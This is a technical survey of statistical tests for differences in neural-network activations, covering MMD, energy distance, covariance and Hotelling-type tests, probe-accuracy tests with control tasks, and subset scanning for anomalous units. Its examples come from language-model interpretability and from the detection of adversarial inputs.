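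In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used the energy distance to compare texts of different lengths. They treated each text as a collection of token activations from Gemma-3-27B, which has 5,376 units per layer at the point they measured. The 51 texts described depression symptoms of three kinds: mood, physical symptoms and suicidality. They computed a ratio of between-group to within-group variation from the distances between texts, and obtained p-values from 9,999 permutations.

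This ratio can be large because one group is more spread out, even if the group centres coincide. Zhu and colleagues therefore considered only layers where a separate test found no significant difference in spread. With only eight texts in the suicidality group, that test could easily miss a real difference. They also chose the layer with the highest ratio out of 63, so an ordinary p-value for that layer overstates the evidence.

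Their pilot experiment also had a confound. One questionnaire stood apart from all the others because it used bullet points, so they had to rewrite every text in a standard style. MMD and the energy distance are sensitive to any difference between groups, which makes them especially likely to detect differences in formatting.

### Why power falls as units are added

Suppose there are 1,000 independent units with variance 1, and only one unit's mean differs between the groups, by one standard deviation. The squared distance between two inputs from the same group averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89, and between two inputs from different groups it averages 2,001. MMD and the energy distance both have to detect this difference of 1 by averaging over many pairs.

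Reddi and colleagues calculated that, for a fixed difference in means and a bandwidth near the median distance, MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/d as the number of units d grows. The chance variation under the null shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√d, so the signal weakens relative to the noise. The energy distance has the same problem. With 50 inputs per group, the sum of squares detects this shift about 95% of the time in a set of 10 units, 50% in a set of 100 and 14% in a set of 1,000. In large sets, MMD with the median bandwidth has similar power against such shifts.

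Earlier experiments had seemed to give conflicting results on how much power falls as the dimension grows. Reddi and colleagues traced the conflict to the choice of simulated difference. In one 2012 paper, Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate, so the total difference grew with the dimension and power barely fell. In another, they shifted only one coordinate, and power fell fast. Adding units to a set therefore increases power if enough of them differ between the groups, and reduces it if they mostly add noise.

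MMD also loses much of its advantage over tests of means in high dimensions. With many weakly correlated units, all pairwise distances are nearly equal, so the kernel is almost linear in squared distance. MMD then responds mainly to differences in means and overall spread. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports a similar failure in distance-based tests for dependence, which have only trivial power in high dimensions when the variables are nonlinearly dependent but uncorrelated.

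### Comparing covariance matrices

Researchers can also test directly for differences in spread and correlation. One statistic is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the two groups' covariance matrices. The square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm of the difference. In the two-unit example, the correlation is +0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other, so the two off-diagonal entries of the difference each contribute 1.6², for a total of 5.12.

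This statistic does not detect differences in means, or differences in shape that leave the variances and covariances unchanged. For a layer of 768 units, it also requires estimating 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, and the noise in all of them enters the sum. That noise can easily hide a change in correlation between only a few pairs of units.

### Concept pairs in GPT-OSS-20B and BERT

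Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested both means and covariances of activations in the final layers of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (2025), with 2,880 units, and BERT-large (2018), with 1,024. They compared three pairs of concepts, with 100 sentences per concept, and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens.

For the means, they divided the average cosine distance between sentences from different classes by the average distance between sentences in the same class. A ratio of 1 indicates no separation. For the covariances, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the activations to the 50 directions along which the data vary most. They then divided the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two covariance matrices by the average norm of the two matrices, and compared the result with those from 1,000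 random relabellings. The table lists GPT-OSS-20B first and BERT second.

| Concept pair | Distance ratio | Covariance difference | Covariance p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Hate speech and non-hate speech | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

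Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as concepts become harder for people to tell apart, and that neither the means nor the covariances reliably distinguish hate speech from other tweets. The contrast between the academic pairs and the tweets is large, but in BERT the two branches of computer science have a slightly higher distance ratio than computer science and Shakespeare, which doesn't fit the trend.

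A ratio of 1.012 is also compatible with different amounts of separation. If the activations vary equally in d independent directions, a gap of Δ standard deviations between the class means gives a ratio of about 1 + Δ²/(2d). At a ratio of 1.012, the best linear rule would classify about 57% of sentences correctly with 5 directions, 71% with 50, and 99% with 1,024. The averaging could also produce a similar ratio. If the within-class average includes each sentence's zero distance to itself, two identical classes of 100 sentences give a ratio of 100/99, or about 1.010.

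Ponde and colleagues report no p-value for the difference in means, although their data would support a useful test. With 100 sentences per class and 50 dimensions, Hotelling's statistic is well defined and would have about 80% power to detect a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, at which a linear rule is right about two-thirds of the time. The test could easily miss smaller gaps. The PCA projection can also discard a shift between the classes, because PCA ignores the labels. In the earlier pair of units with a correlation of 0.9, reducing two dimensions to one would keep the sum of the units and discard their difference, where the shift was easy to detect.

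The covariance test has much less data for each quantity it estimates, because we estimate the 1,275 distinct entries of each matrix from only 100 sentences. Two samples from the same distribution would give a covariance difference of about 0.8 on this scale if all 50 directions had equal variance, and around 0.16 if one direction dominated. We can therefore conclude little from the observed differences of 0.416 and 0.492 until we compare them with the relabelled data. BERT has the larger difference but also the larger p-value.

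The p-value of 0.025 for GPT-OSS-20B equals the Bonferroni cut-off for two models, and with 1,000 relabellings it has a standard error of about 0.005. When the researchers put a classification instruction before each sentence, the p-values rose to 0.058 and 0.165. These results are at most weak evidence of a difference in covariance, and poor evidence that there is none. Even for a single direction chosen in advance, a test reaches 80% power only when the variance in one class is about 1.75 times the variance in the other. For a single pair of directions, the same power requires a correlation to change from 0 to about 0.38. Showing that two classes are nearly the same requires an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that they differ by at least some stated amount. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests using MMD.

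The results for the academic pairs are much clearer, but they don't isolate the covariance. Relabelling mixes the two classes, so the gap between their means adds variance to both shuffled groups and changes the null distribution of the covariance statistic. Subtracting each class's mean before shuffling would largely avoid this problem. The academic classes also differ in style, since one contains lines from Shakespeare and another contains textbook definitions. The tweets all come from one collection about the 2020 US election, which makes them a fairer test of the concept itself.

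### Which test suits which difference

The number of affected units matters as much as the kind of difference. Chen and Qin simulated 1,000 independent variables with 30 observations per group. When 44 variables shifted by about 0.56 standard deviations, their test had 99% power, compared with 66% for separate t-tests with a Bonferroni correction. When only six variables shifted, by about 0.93 standard deviations, their test had 41% power and the separate tests had 84%. Chen and Qin write that their test is more powerful in this sparsest case, but in their results this is true only with 10 observations per group, where both methods had at most 10% power.

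In the table below, "none" means the test has no useful power with any number of inputs. The ratings assume moderate sample sizes, and "large set" means hundreds of units or more.

| Difference between the groups | Hotelling with shrinkage | Chen–Qin | MMD or energy distance | Covariance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts in the means of many units | Good | Good | Good | None |
| A shift in the means of a few units in a large set | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
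| A shift in the means along a low-variance direction | Good | Weak | Weak | None |
| Different spread in many units | None | None | Good | Good |
| Different spread in a few units in a large set | None | None | Weak | Weak |
| Different correlations in a small set | None | None | Good | Good |
| Different correlations between a few pairs in a large set | None | None | Weak | Weak |
| Different shape with the same means and covariances | None | None | Good in small sets | None |

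## Using a linear probe as the test

A linear probe predicts the group label from the activations, so its accuracy can also serve as a test statistic. If the activations have the same distribution in both groups, no classifier can beat chance on inputs it has not seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure for any kind of classifier:

1. Label each input 0 or 1 by group, shuffle the inputs and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
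2. Train the classifier on the training set.
3. Count its correct predictions on the held-out set.
4. Compare the count with a binomial distribution, which gives the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

Suppose we have 100 true and 100 false sentences, and hold out half of each. A probe with no information will get at least 59 of the 100 held-out sentences right about 4.4% of the time, and at least 58 right about 6.7% of the time. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if the probe gets 59 or more right.

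When the groups differ in size, a probe can be accurate without using the activations. For example, if 90% of the sentences are true, always guessing "true" is right 90% of the time. Averaging the accuracies within the two groups solves this, because chance is then 50% regardless of the groups' sizes.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give the approximate power. If the probe's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n held-out inputs, the power at the 0.05 level is

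Φ((ε√n − 0.822) / √(¼ − ε²)).

A probe that is right 60% of the time needs about 150 held-out inputs for 80% power, and one that is right 55% of the time needs about 620. But holding out more inputs leaves fewer for training, which usually makes the probe less accurate.

*Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing accuracy with a p-value. An accuracy of 52% is unremarkable with 100 held-out inputs, but with 10,000 it has a p-value of about 0.00003. An accuracy of 50% also doesn't show that the groups are alike. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) gives examples where a classifier has chance accuracy on clearly different distributions because it has too few samples or is too simple. A logistic regression probe is too simple for the two-unit example with reversed correlations, so its accuracy stays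 near 50% however many inputs we collect.

### Why the binomial test fails with cross-validation

Holding out half the inputs wastes data, so researchers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the inputs into several folds and, for each fold, train a probe on the other folds and test it on that one. With 200 inputs this gives 200 predictions, but the predictions are not independent, because the inputs that test one probe also help to train the others.

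With two folds, for example, the groups' sample averages will differ by chance in each fold even when the groups have the same distribution. If these differences point in similar directions in both folds, the probe trained on each fold will do well on the other, so one coincidence raises both accuracies. For a probe based on the difference in means, with many independent units of equal variance, the two accuracies have a correlation of about 2/π, or 0.64. The variance of the overall accuracy is then 1.64 times the binomial variance, and a binomial test at the 0.05 level has a false-positive rate of about 10%.

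Cross-validation can also push accuracy far below chance. Suppose there are ten true and ten false sentences, each fold contains one sentence, and the classifier ignores the activations and guesses the more common label in its training set. Leaving out a true sentence leaves nine true and ten false, so the classifier guesses "false", and leaving out a false sentence makes it guess "true". It gets all 20 sentences wrong, which coin tosses would do about once in a million tries.

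Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, measured how often tests gave false positives on simulated brain scans that contained only noise. Each data set had 512 voxels and 15 blocks of scans per condition, and they left out one block from each condition at a time. A binomial test that treated the 15 test sets as coin tosses rejected the null in none of 1,000 data sets. When they tested each block ten times, with a different partner from the other condition each time, and treated the results as 150 tosses, the test rejected the null in 16% of the data sets. A t-test on the accuracies from different folds also gave too many false positives, so error bars based on the variation between folds are misleading.

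These errors can change a study's conclusions. In *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) found significant accuracy in three of 16 patients with disorders of consciousness with a binomial test, but in only one with a permutation test. In a separate experiment on Parkinson's disease, only the permutation test gave a significant result.

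A valid permutation test shuffles the labels and repeats the whole cross-validation each time. It must also preserve any dependence between observations. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other, and when Schreiber and Krekelberg shuffled the labels of individual scans, they still got too many false positives. Shuffling whole blocks brought the rate down to the intended 5%. In a language model, activations from tokens in the same sentence are similarly dependent. A researcher who uses several tokens per sentence should keep each sentence's tokens in the same fold and give them the same shuffled label.

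*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*, by Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, describes two valid permutation tests for a single train-test split. One keeps the trained probe and shuffles only the held-out labels. The other shuffles all the labels and trains a new probe each time, which takes longer but may have more power.

### Accuracy tests in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers have used classifier accuracy as a test for years. In *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) compared it with direct two-group tests. They used permutation p-values for every method, so that differences in power came from the statistics. Their basic simulation had 40 observations of 23 independent variables, and the two groups' means differed by the same amount in every variable. They generated 1,000 data sets at each signal strength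 and shuffled the labels 300 times for each test.

All the tests kept their false-positive rates at about 5% or below. The direct tests had more power, especially for shifts of intermediate size. For those shifts, Hotelling's test rejected roughly twice as often as a test based on the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a linear classifier that uses the same averages and covariance matrix. The LDA test measured accuracy on the training data, so the comparison isolates the power lost by reducing each prediction to right or wrong.

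The results were similar with 400 observations of 230 variables. With heavy-tailed data, the direct tests still did better, but by a smaller margin. When the shift lay along a low-variance direction of correlated variables, neither approach was clearly better, and the best methods did not use regularisation such as shrinkage.

Rosenblatt and colleagues then analysed recordings from about 200 people, each of whom heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. They divided the brain into overlapping regions of 27 voxels and controlled the false discovery rate at 0.05. The Srivastava–Du test found 1,232 regions that distinguished the two kinds of sound. A test based on the cross-validated accuracy of a linear support vector machine found 441, including 399 that the Srivastava–Du test also found. Nobody knows which regions truly differ, so these counts do not measure power directly. But both methods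 used the same permutations and error control, so the Srivastava–Du test most plausibly found more regions because it has higher power.

Accuracy tests have low power partly because accuracy takes only a few possible values. With 20 held-out inputs, 14 correct predictions give a p-value of 0.058 and 15 give 0.021, so a test at the 0.05 level has a false-positive rate of only 2.1%. In the preprint of the same study, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017) used random tie-breaking to raise the rate to 5%, but power improved only slightly, so this is not the main cause. Accuracy also discards the distance from the decision boundary, so an input barely on the correct side counts the same as one far beyond it.

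Another drawback is that splitting the data leaves fewer inputs to train the probe. Measuring accuracy on the training set avoids the split, but fails when there are more units than inputs. With 100 inputs and 768 units, an unregularised linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly. Its training accuracy is then 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the test has no power.

Tuning the classifier for prediction can also reduce power. In the simulations, a support vector machine with strong, fixed regularisation had more power than one whose regularisation was chosen by cross-validation. Repeatedly drawing training samples with replacement, and averaging each input's results over the samples that left it out, improved the accuracy tests but did not close the gap.

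Lopez-Paz and Oquab had reached a more favourable conclusion about classifiers. Using 216 held-out examples, their small neural network distinguished conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning with a power of 1.00, compared with 0.906 for MMD. Rosenblatt and colleagues respond that a classifier may learn useful features when data are plentiful relative to the dimension, but not from only 40 observations. That limitation is relevant to hidden layers with thousands of units, although researchers can often obtain many more inputs for a language model than brain scans.

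### The price of using accuracy

Kim and colleagues calculated how much power the accuracy test loses in one setting. They assume normal activations with the same covariance matrix Σ in both groups, a number of units d that grows in proportion to the total number of inputs n, and a small difference in means δ. With equal groups, define

s = n δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / √(32d).

At the 0.05 level, Hotelling's test with a known covariance matrix has power of about Φ(−1.645 + s). A test based on LDA's held-out accuracy, with half the inputs used for training, has power of about Φ(−1.645 + s/√π). The accuracy test's relative efficiency is therefore 1/√π, or 0.564, so it needs at least 1.77 times as many inputs for the same power. The constant is the same if both methods ignore correlations, as the Bai–Saranadasa and Srivastava–Du tests do.

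This constant is the product of two factors. Using half the inputs for training multiplies s by 1/√2, and reducing the held-out scores to right or wrong multiplies it by √(2/π). The table shows the loss from each step.

| Statistic | Efficiency | Inputs needed | Power when Hotelling's test has 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's statistic, known covariance | 1 | 1× | 80% |
| Difference in the probe's mean scores on held-out inputs | 0.71 | 1.41× | 55% |
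| Held-out accuracy | 0.56 | 1.77× | 40% |

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 independent units are shifted by 0.3, and the ideal linear rule would classify 93% of inputs correctly. With 25 training inputs per group, a probe that weights each unit by its difference in means gets only about 68% right. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the probe classifies at least 32 of the 50 held-out inputs correctly, which happens a little under 80% of the time. The sum of squares, which uses all 100 inputs, has more than 99% power.

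Detecting a difference between groups takes fewer inputs than learning to classify them well. Kim and colleagues note that, for a fixed value of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the number of inputs needed grows roughly with √d for detection but typically with d for accurate classification. In a large layer, a probe can therefore have poor accuracy even when a direct test would reliably detect the difference.

The accuracy test does relatively better with heavy-tailed activations, because an extreme activation can cause at most one wrong prediction. For t distributions, the efficiency given by the formula rises from 0.564 towards 0.75 as the degrees of freedom fall to four. Kim and colleagues recommend a direct test when data are scarce and the researcher can specify the likely difference, and a flexible classifier when the difference is hard to specify and the data are abundant or highly structured.

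### Testing the probe's score

A probe computes a continuous score for each input, b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_dx_d, before it chooses a label. Kim and colleagues recount that Friedman proposed in 2004 to train a classifier on all the inputs, score each one, and compare the two groups' scores with a single-variable test such as Mann–Whitney. Because the classifier was trained on these labels, the groups' scores will differ even under the null, so a valid p-value requires repeatedly shuffling the labels and retraining the classifier each time.

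If we score only held-out inputs, a standard Mann–Whitney test is valid. Dividing its U by the number of cross-group pairs gives the probe's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen input from one group scores higher than one from the other. For normal scores with equal variances, this rank test needs only about 5% more held-out inputs than a t-test, so most of the information that accuracy discards is in the order of the scores.

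Another option is to compare the mean scores. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) explains that ignoring a classifier's confidence can greatly increase the variance of the statistic. It also proves that the accuracy test and the mean-score test are both forms of MMD with a learned kernel. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) uses permutation p-values for both tests.

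*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* uses a classifier's predicted probability of each group. For known group sizes, the odds of belonging to group B equal the ratio of the two groups' probability densities times a constant. A classifier that estimated these odds perfectly would give the likelihood ratio, so a test based on it would lose no information asymptotically. A linear probe generally estimates them imperfectly. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) reports that a test based on conformal methods, which rank scores against a calibration sample, is much more robust to a weak classifier than the usual accuracy test.

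None of this helps when the score contains no signal, as in the two-unit example. Adding the product x₁x₂ as an extra input would solve that example, but a layer of 768 units has 294,528 pairwise products.

### What a probe adds

A probe can label individual inputs, including new ones, whereas a direct test gives only a p-value. Rosenblatt and colleagues accept that accuracy is the right measure when the aim is to use a particular predictor, as in medical diagnosis or a brain–computer interface. Detecting false statements from a model's activations also requires a predictor. The probe's confident mistakes on held-out data may also reveal mislabelled sentences or a kind of sentence that it handles badly.

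Testing the probe on new data can also expose confounds. In the GPT-2 experiment on John and Mary, the feature that best distinguished failures from successes responded to the phrase "the keys". A probe for failure could rely on the same phrase and still score well on held-out prompts from the same collection. Its accuracy would probably fall on prompts with other objects, but a p-value from the original data would not reveal the problem.

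The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, which researchers can examine or use in an intervention. Hotelling's test implicitly uses a direction too, S⁻¹(m_B − m_A), the same direction LDA finds, so this advantage is limited. A more distinctive advantage of a probe is that we can measure how well its direction works on other inputs.

| Method | Labels needed | Output | Differences it can detect |
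|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | A group label for each training and test input | A score and label for each input, a direction, and a p-value for the set | Differences in means |
| Hotelling or Chen–Qin | A group label for each input | A p-value for the set | Differences in means |
| MMD or energy distance | A group label for each input | A p-value for the set | Any difference in small sets, but mainly means and overall spread in large ones |
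| Subset scan | A reference set of normal inputs | A list of suspect inputs and units | Unusual activations shared by some inputs and units |

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's high accuracy may come from something other than the property the researcher wants to study. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that predicts parts of speech. It could label "walk" as a verb by memorizing the label for that word, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

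Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech and uses that label every time the word appears. A new probe of the same design then tries to predict these labels. It can succeed on held-out text only by learning which label belongs to which word. The probe's selectivity is

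accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. Multilayer probes were more accurate on the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words. Changes to the design of multilayer probes could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to regularise them, often didn't help.

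A permutation test shuffles the labels of independent inputs. Memorising the training labels then does not help on the held-out inputs, so expected accuracy is at chance even for a very flexible probe. Accuracy significantly above this null is therefore good evidence that the activations carry information about the label. A control task instead estimates how much of the accuracy a probe could achieve by memorising words.

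Some later work uses the term for ordinary shuffling. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times and subtracts the average accuracy on the shuffled data. Ten shuffles give a useful baseline but can't show significance at the 0.05 level, because the smallest possible empirical p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. For numerical targets, the paper reports 1 − (probe error / control error), which is zero if the two errors are equal and one if the probe makes no errors.

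Low selectivity can also be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses prompts reached 94.28% accuracy on parts of speech and 74.48% on the control task. The difference, a selectivity of 19.80 points, made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels depends only on the probe. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes it easier to learn a random label for each word, so the same probe can learn random labels better from some representations than from others.

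Even high selectivity doesn't show that a representation encodes the tested property if another property predicts the same labels. A probe that relied on "the keys" to predict GPT-2's failures would appear selective, because it would do much better on the real labels than on randomly assigned ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong in such cases.

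A control is more informative when it preserves the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when researchers patch it into another run. States at earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between state and outcome. The real probes had a higher AUC than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

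## Searching for the set of units that differs most

A subset scan needs only a reference set of normal inputs. It searches for both the suspect test inputs and the units, whereas direct tests and probes need labelled inputs and a set of units fixed in advance.

The method began in disease surveillance. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, gives the example of a 20% rise in fever cases at three hospitals. The rise is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation at any one hospital, and counts from the unaffected hospitals obscure it in the citywide total. A scan searches for the group of hospitals where the excess is clearest.

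*Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) extended the search to choose rows and columns of a table together. One of its examples is a table of customs records, with a row for each container and columns for attributes such as country and weight. If a smuggler hollows out pineapples and fills them with drugs, several pineapple shipments from one country may each be slightly too heavy. Researchers who scan neural networks use the same algorithm, with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

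### Turning activations into p-values

The first step replaces every activation in the test table with its empirical p-value, which is small if few reference inputs gave that unit an activation as large. This puts all the units on one scale, because a p-value of 0.01 is equally rare for every unit, while an activation of 3 may be common for one unit and very rare for another. It also avoids assumptions about the shape of the activation distribution. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (2020), Cintas, Speakman and colleagues found that activations in some layers were highly skewed or had two peaks.

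Many units output exactly zero for most inputs, which creates ties between activations. Suppose 700 of 999 reference inputs give a unit an activation of zero and the other 299 give it a positive one. A test activation of zero then has a p-value of 1. On normal inputs, only about 30% of this unit's p-values will be at or below 0.5, instead of the 50% assumed in the scan. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this as a bias towards higher p-values. This bias can hide a real excess of small p-values.

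McFowland and colleagues remove the bias by giving each value a range of p-values and counting the fraction of that range below the threshold. Here the range for a zero runs from 0.299 to 1, so at a threshold of 0.5 a zero counts as 0.29 of a small p-value, which brings the expected total back to 50%. Rateike and colleagues instead draw one p-value at random from the range. In their 2020 scans, Cintas and colleagues used only the upper end of the range, as a simplification.

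### Two ways to score a sub-table

A sub-table consists of some of the inputs and some of the units. It contains N p-values, of which N_α are at or below a threshold α. If all the inputs are normal and the researcher picks the sub-table without looking at the p-values, the expected value of N_α is αN, even if the units are correlated. The score measures how far N_α exceeds αN.

Higher Criticism is

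(N_α − αN) / √(Nα(1 − α)).

This is the excess divided by the standard deviation that the count would have if the p-values were independent.

The Berk–Jones score is

N × [r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))],

where r = N_α/N is the observed share of small p-values. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Under the null, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the alternative, they are denser below α than above it. The score uses the densities that best fit the data. If r is 0.20 and α is 0.05, for example, the best fit has four times the null density below the threshold and 0.84 times the null density above it.

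With α = 0.05, the two scores rank these sub-tables in opposite orders:

| Small p-values | Share | Berk–Jones | Higher Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 out of 100 | 20% | 14.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 out of 10 | 60% | 11.4 | 8.0 |

For a fixed share of small p-values, the Berk–Jones score grows in proportion to N, while the Higher Criticism score grows only with √N. A large sub-table can therefore outscore a smaller one with a higher share more easily under Berk–Jones. For example, if 60% of the p-values in a sub-table are small, adding a few more entries raises the Berk–Jones score when over 26% of the new p-values are small, but raises the Higher Criticism score only when over 32.5% are.

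The gap is much wider at low thresholds. At α = 0.001, a single p-value of 0.001 has a Higher Criticism score of 31.6, compared with 6.9 for the block of 100. Its Berk–Jones score is 6.9, about half the block's 14.0. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, note that Higher Criticism tends to return small subsets with extreme p-values, and they used Berk–Jones for most of their experiments. Rateike and colleagues chose Higher Criticism because they expected only 10–20% of their test sentences to be anomalous. They also tried only thresholds of 0.05 and above, at which a single p-value can score at most 4.4.

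Both scores can be misleading. A Higher Criticism score of 6.9 suggests an excess of 6.9 standard deviations, but the excess is only 2.2 standard deviations if the units come in blocks of ten identical copies, as in the earlier example. The Berk–Jones formula also gives high scores to sub-tables with fewer small p-values than expected, and so does Higher Criticism when the numerator is an absolute value, as in the network papers. A scan for unusually small p-values should set the score to zero in such cases, as Neill does for disease counts below expectation.

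The scan computes the score at many thresholds and keeps the highest, so it can detect either a few very small p-values or a larger number of moderately small ones. It only needs to try the p-values in the table as thresholds, because raising α between two neighbouring p-values increases the expected count and leaves the observed count unchanged. In practice, researchers often use a fixed grid. Rateike and colleagues used ten thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. Researchers can lower the upper limit if they expect extreme anomalies.

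### Why J subsets are enough

A layer of J units has 2^J subsets, but the scan avoids trying them all by using what Neill calls the linear-time subset scanning property.

Suppose the inputs and the threshold are fixed, and we want to choose the units. We count the small p-values in each unit's column. Every column has the same number of entries, so all sets of k units have the same N, and the highest-scoring set is made up of the k units with the highest counts. We can therefore sort the units by count and score the top one, the top two, and so on up to all J. The best of these J sets is also the best of all 2^J possible sets.

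Neill proved the property for a harder problem, in which the rows have different sizes. In disease surveillance, one area may expect ten times as many cases as another. If a group of areas has C cases and B expected cases, one of the scores that he considers is

C ln(C/B) + B − C

when C exceeds B, and zero otherwise. The right order is then by the ratio of observed to expected cases. Take three areas with 30 cases where we expect 5, 100 where we expect 50, and 100 where we expect 100. Their ratios are 6, 2 and 1. The first area alone scores 28.8, the first two together score 36.8, and all three score 15.8. The other four combinations all score less than 20, so it was safe to ignore them.

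This result removed the need to search only circular areas, as Kulldorff's original 1997 scan did. That restriction kept the number of candidates manageable but gave the scan low power to detect long or irregular outbreaks. It would make even less sense for hidden units, which usually have no spatial layout in which to define a circle.

### Alternating between inputs and units

The property applies when either the inputs or the units are fixed. To choose both, the algorithm alternates:

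1. Pick a random set of units.
2. With those units fixed, find the highest-scoring set of inputs.
3. With those inputs fixed, find the highest-scoring set of units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising.
5. Start again from other random sets, and keep the best result.

Here is a small invented table of p-values. We use the Berk–Jones score and keep the threshold at 0.05 to simplify the arithmetic.

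| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If the search starts with the random units 1, 2 and 4, sentences A, B and C each have two small p-values and the others have none. The sets of the top one, two, three, four and five sentences score 4.1, 8.3, 12.4, 10.0 and 8.3, so the algorithm keeps A, B and C. For these sentences, the six units have 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0 small p-values. The best set is units 1, 2 and 3, with a score of 20.9, even though unit 3 has a p-value of 0.27 for sentence B. Choosing sentences again with these three units gives A, B and C, so the search stops.

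A search that starts from units 5 and 6 stops at a score of 6.0 and never finds the block that scores 20.9. It stops there because only sentence E has small p-values at units 5 and 6, and those two units are also the best set for E.

Each step finds the best set of inputs for the current units, or the best set of units for the current inputs. The score therefore never falls, and the search must eventually stop. It stops at a sub-table that we can't improve by changing only the inputs or only the units. Changing both at once might still improve it, so the algorithm may not find the best sub-table overall.

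Random restarts are the usual remedy. McFowland and colleagues found that 50 restarts located a nearly optimal subset with high probability in their data, and that each search took fewer than three rounds on average. Their data described things like shipments and hospital visits, so these results are only a rough guide for a layer with thousands of correlated units. A sensible check is whether many different starts reach the same highest score.

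The search is fast enough for large test sets. Cintas and colleagues reported in 2021 that, on a desktop computer, computing the p-values and scanning one convolutional layer of an image network took about 62 seconds for one image and 249 seconds for 1,000 images.

The best subset found by an unrestricted search may contain inputs that have little to do with each other. McFowland and colleagues therefore also describe a version that searches separately around each record, using only records that resemble it. For sentences, this would require a measure of similarity, and a poorly chosen measure could split up a real pattern.

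### Scanning one input or a group

The first scans of neural networks examined one input at a time, so each unit had only one p-value. At a fixed threshold, the best set is then all the units with p-values at or below it. The algorithm sorts the units from smallest to largest p-value and scores the set containing the first unit, then the first two, and so on. This finds the optimum without alternation or restarts.

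In 2020, Cintas and colleagues used this method to look for adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier give the wrong label. They scanned autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, and used 7,000 unaltered images as the reference set. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to speech recognition, where an attacker alters a recording slightly so that the network transcribes a sentence of the attacker's choice. Longer recordings produce more activations, so the researchers cut every recording to the length of the shortest.

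An individual scan returns a set of units for every input, including normal ones. For a normal input and 768 independent units, Berk–Jones would typically select about 280 units, with a score of about 280. Higher Criticism with no lower limit on the threshold would select only one or two units in about half of such cases. We can therefore interpret a raw score only by comparing it with the scores of clean data. Group scans need the same comparison, because maximising over many subsets produces high scores even under the null. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (Wang, Neill and Chen, 2022) showed this for connected parts of a graph.

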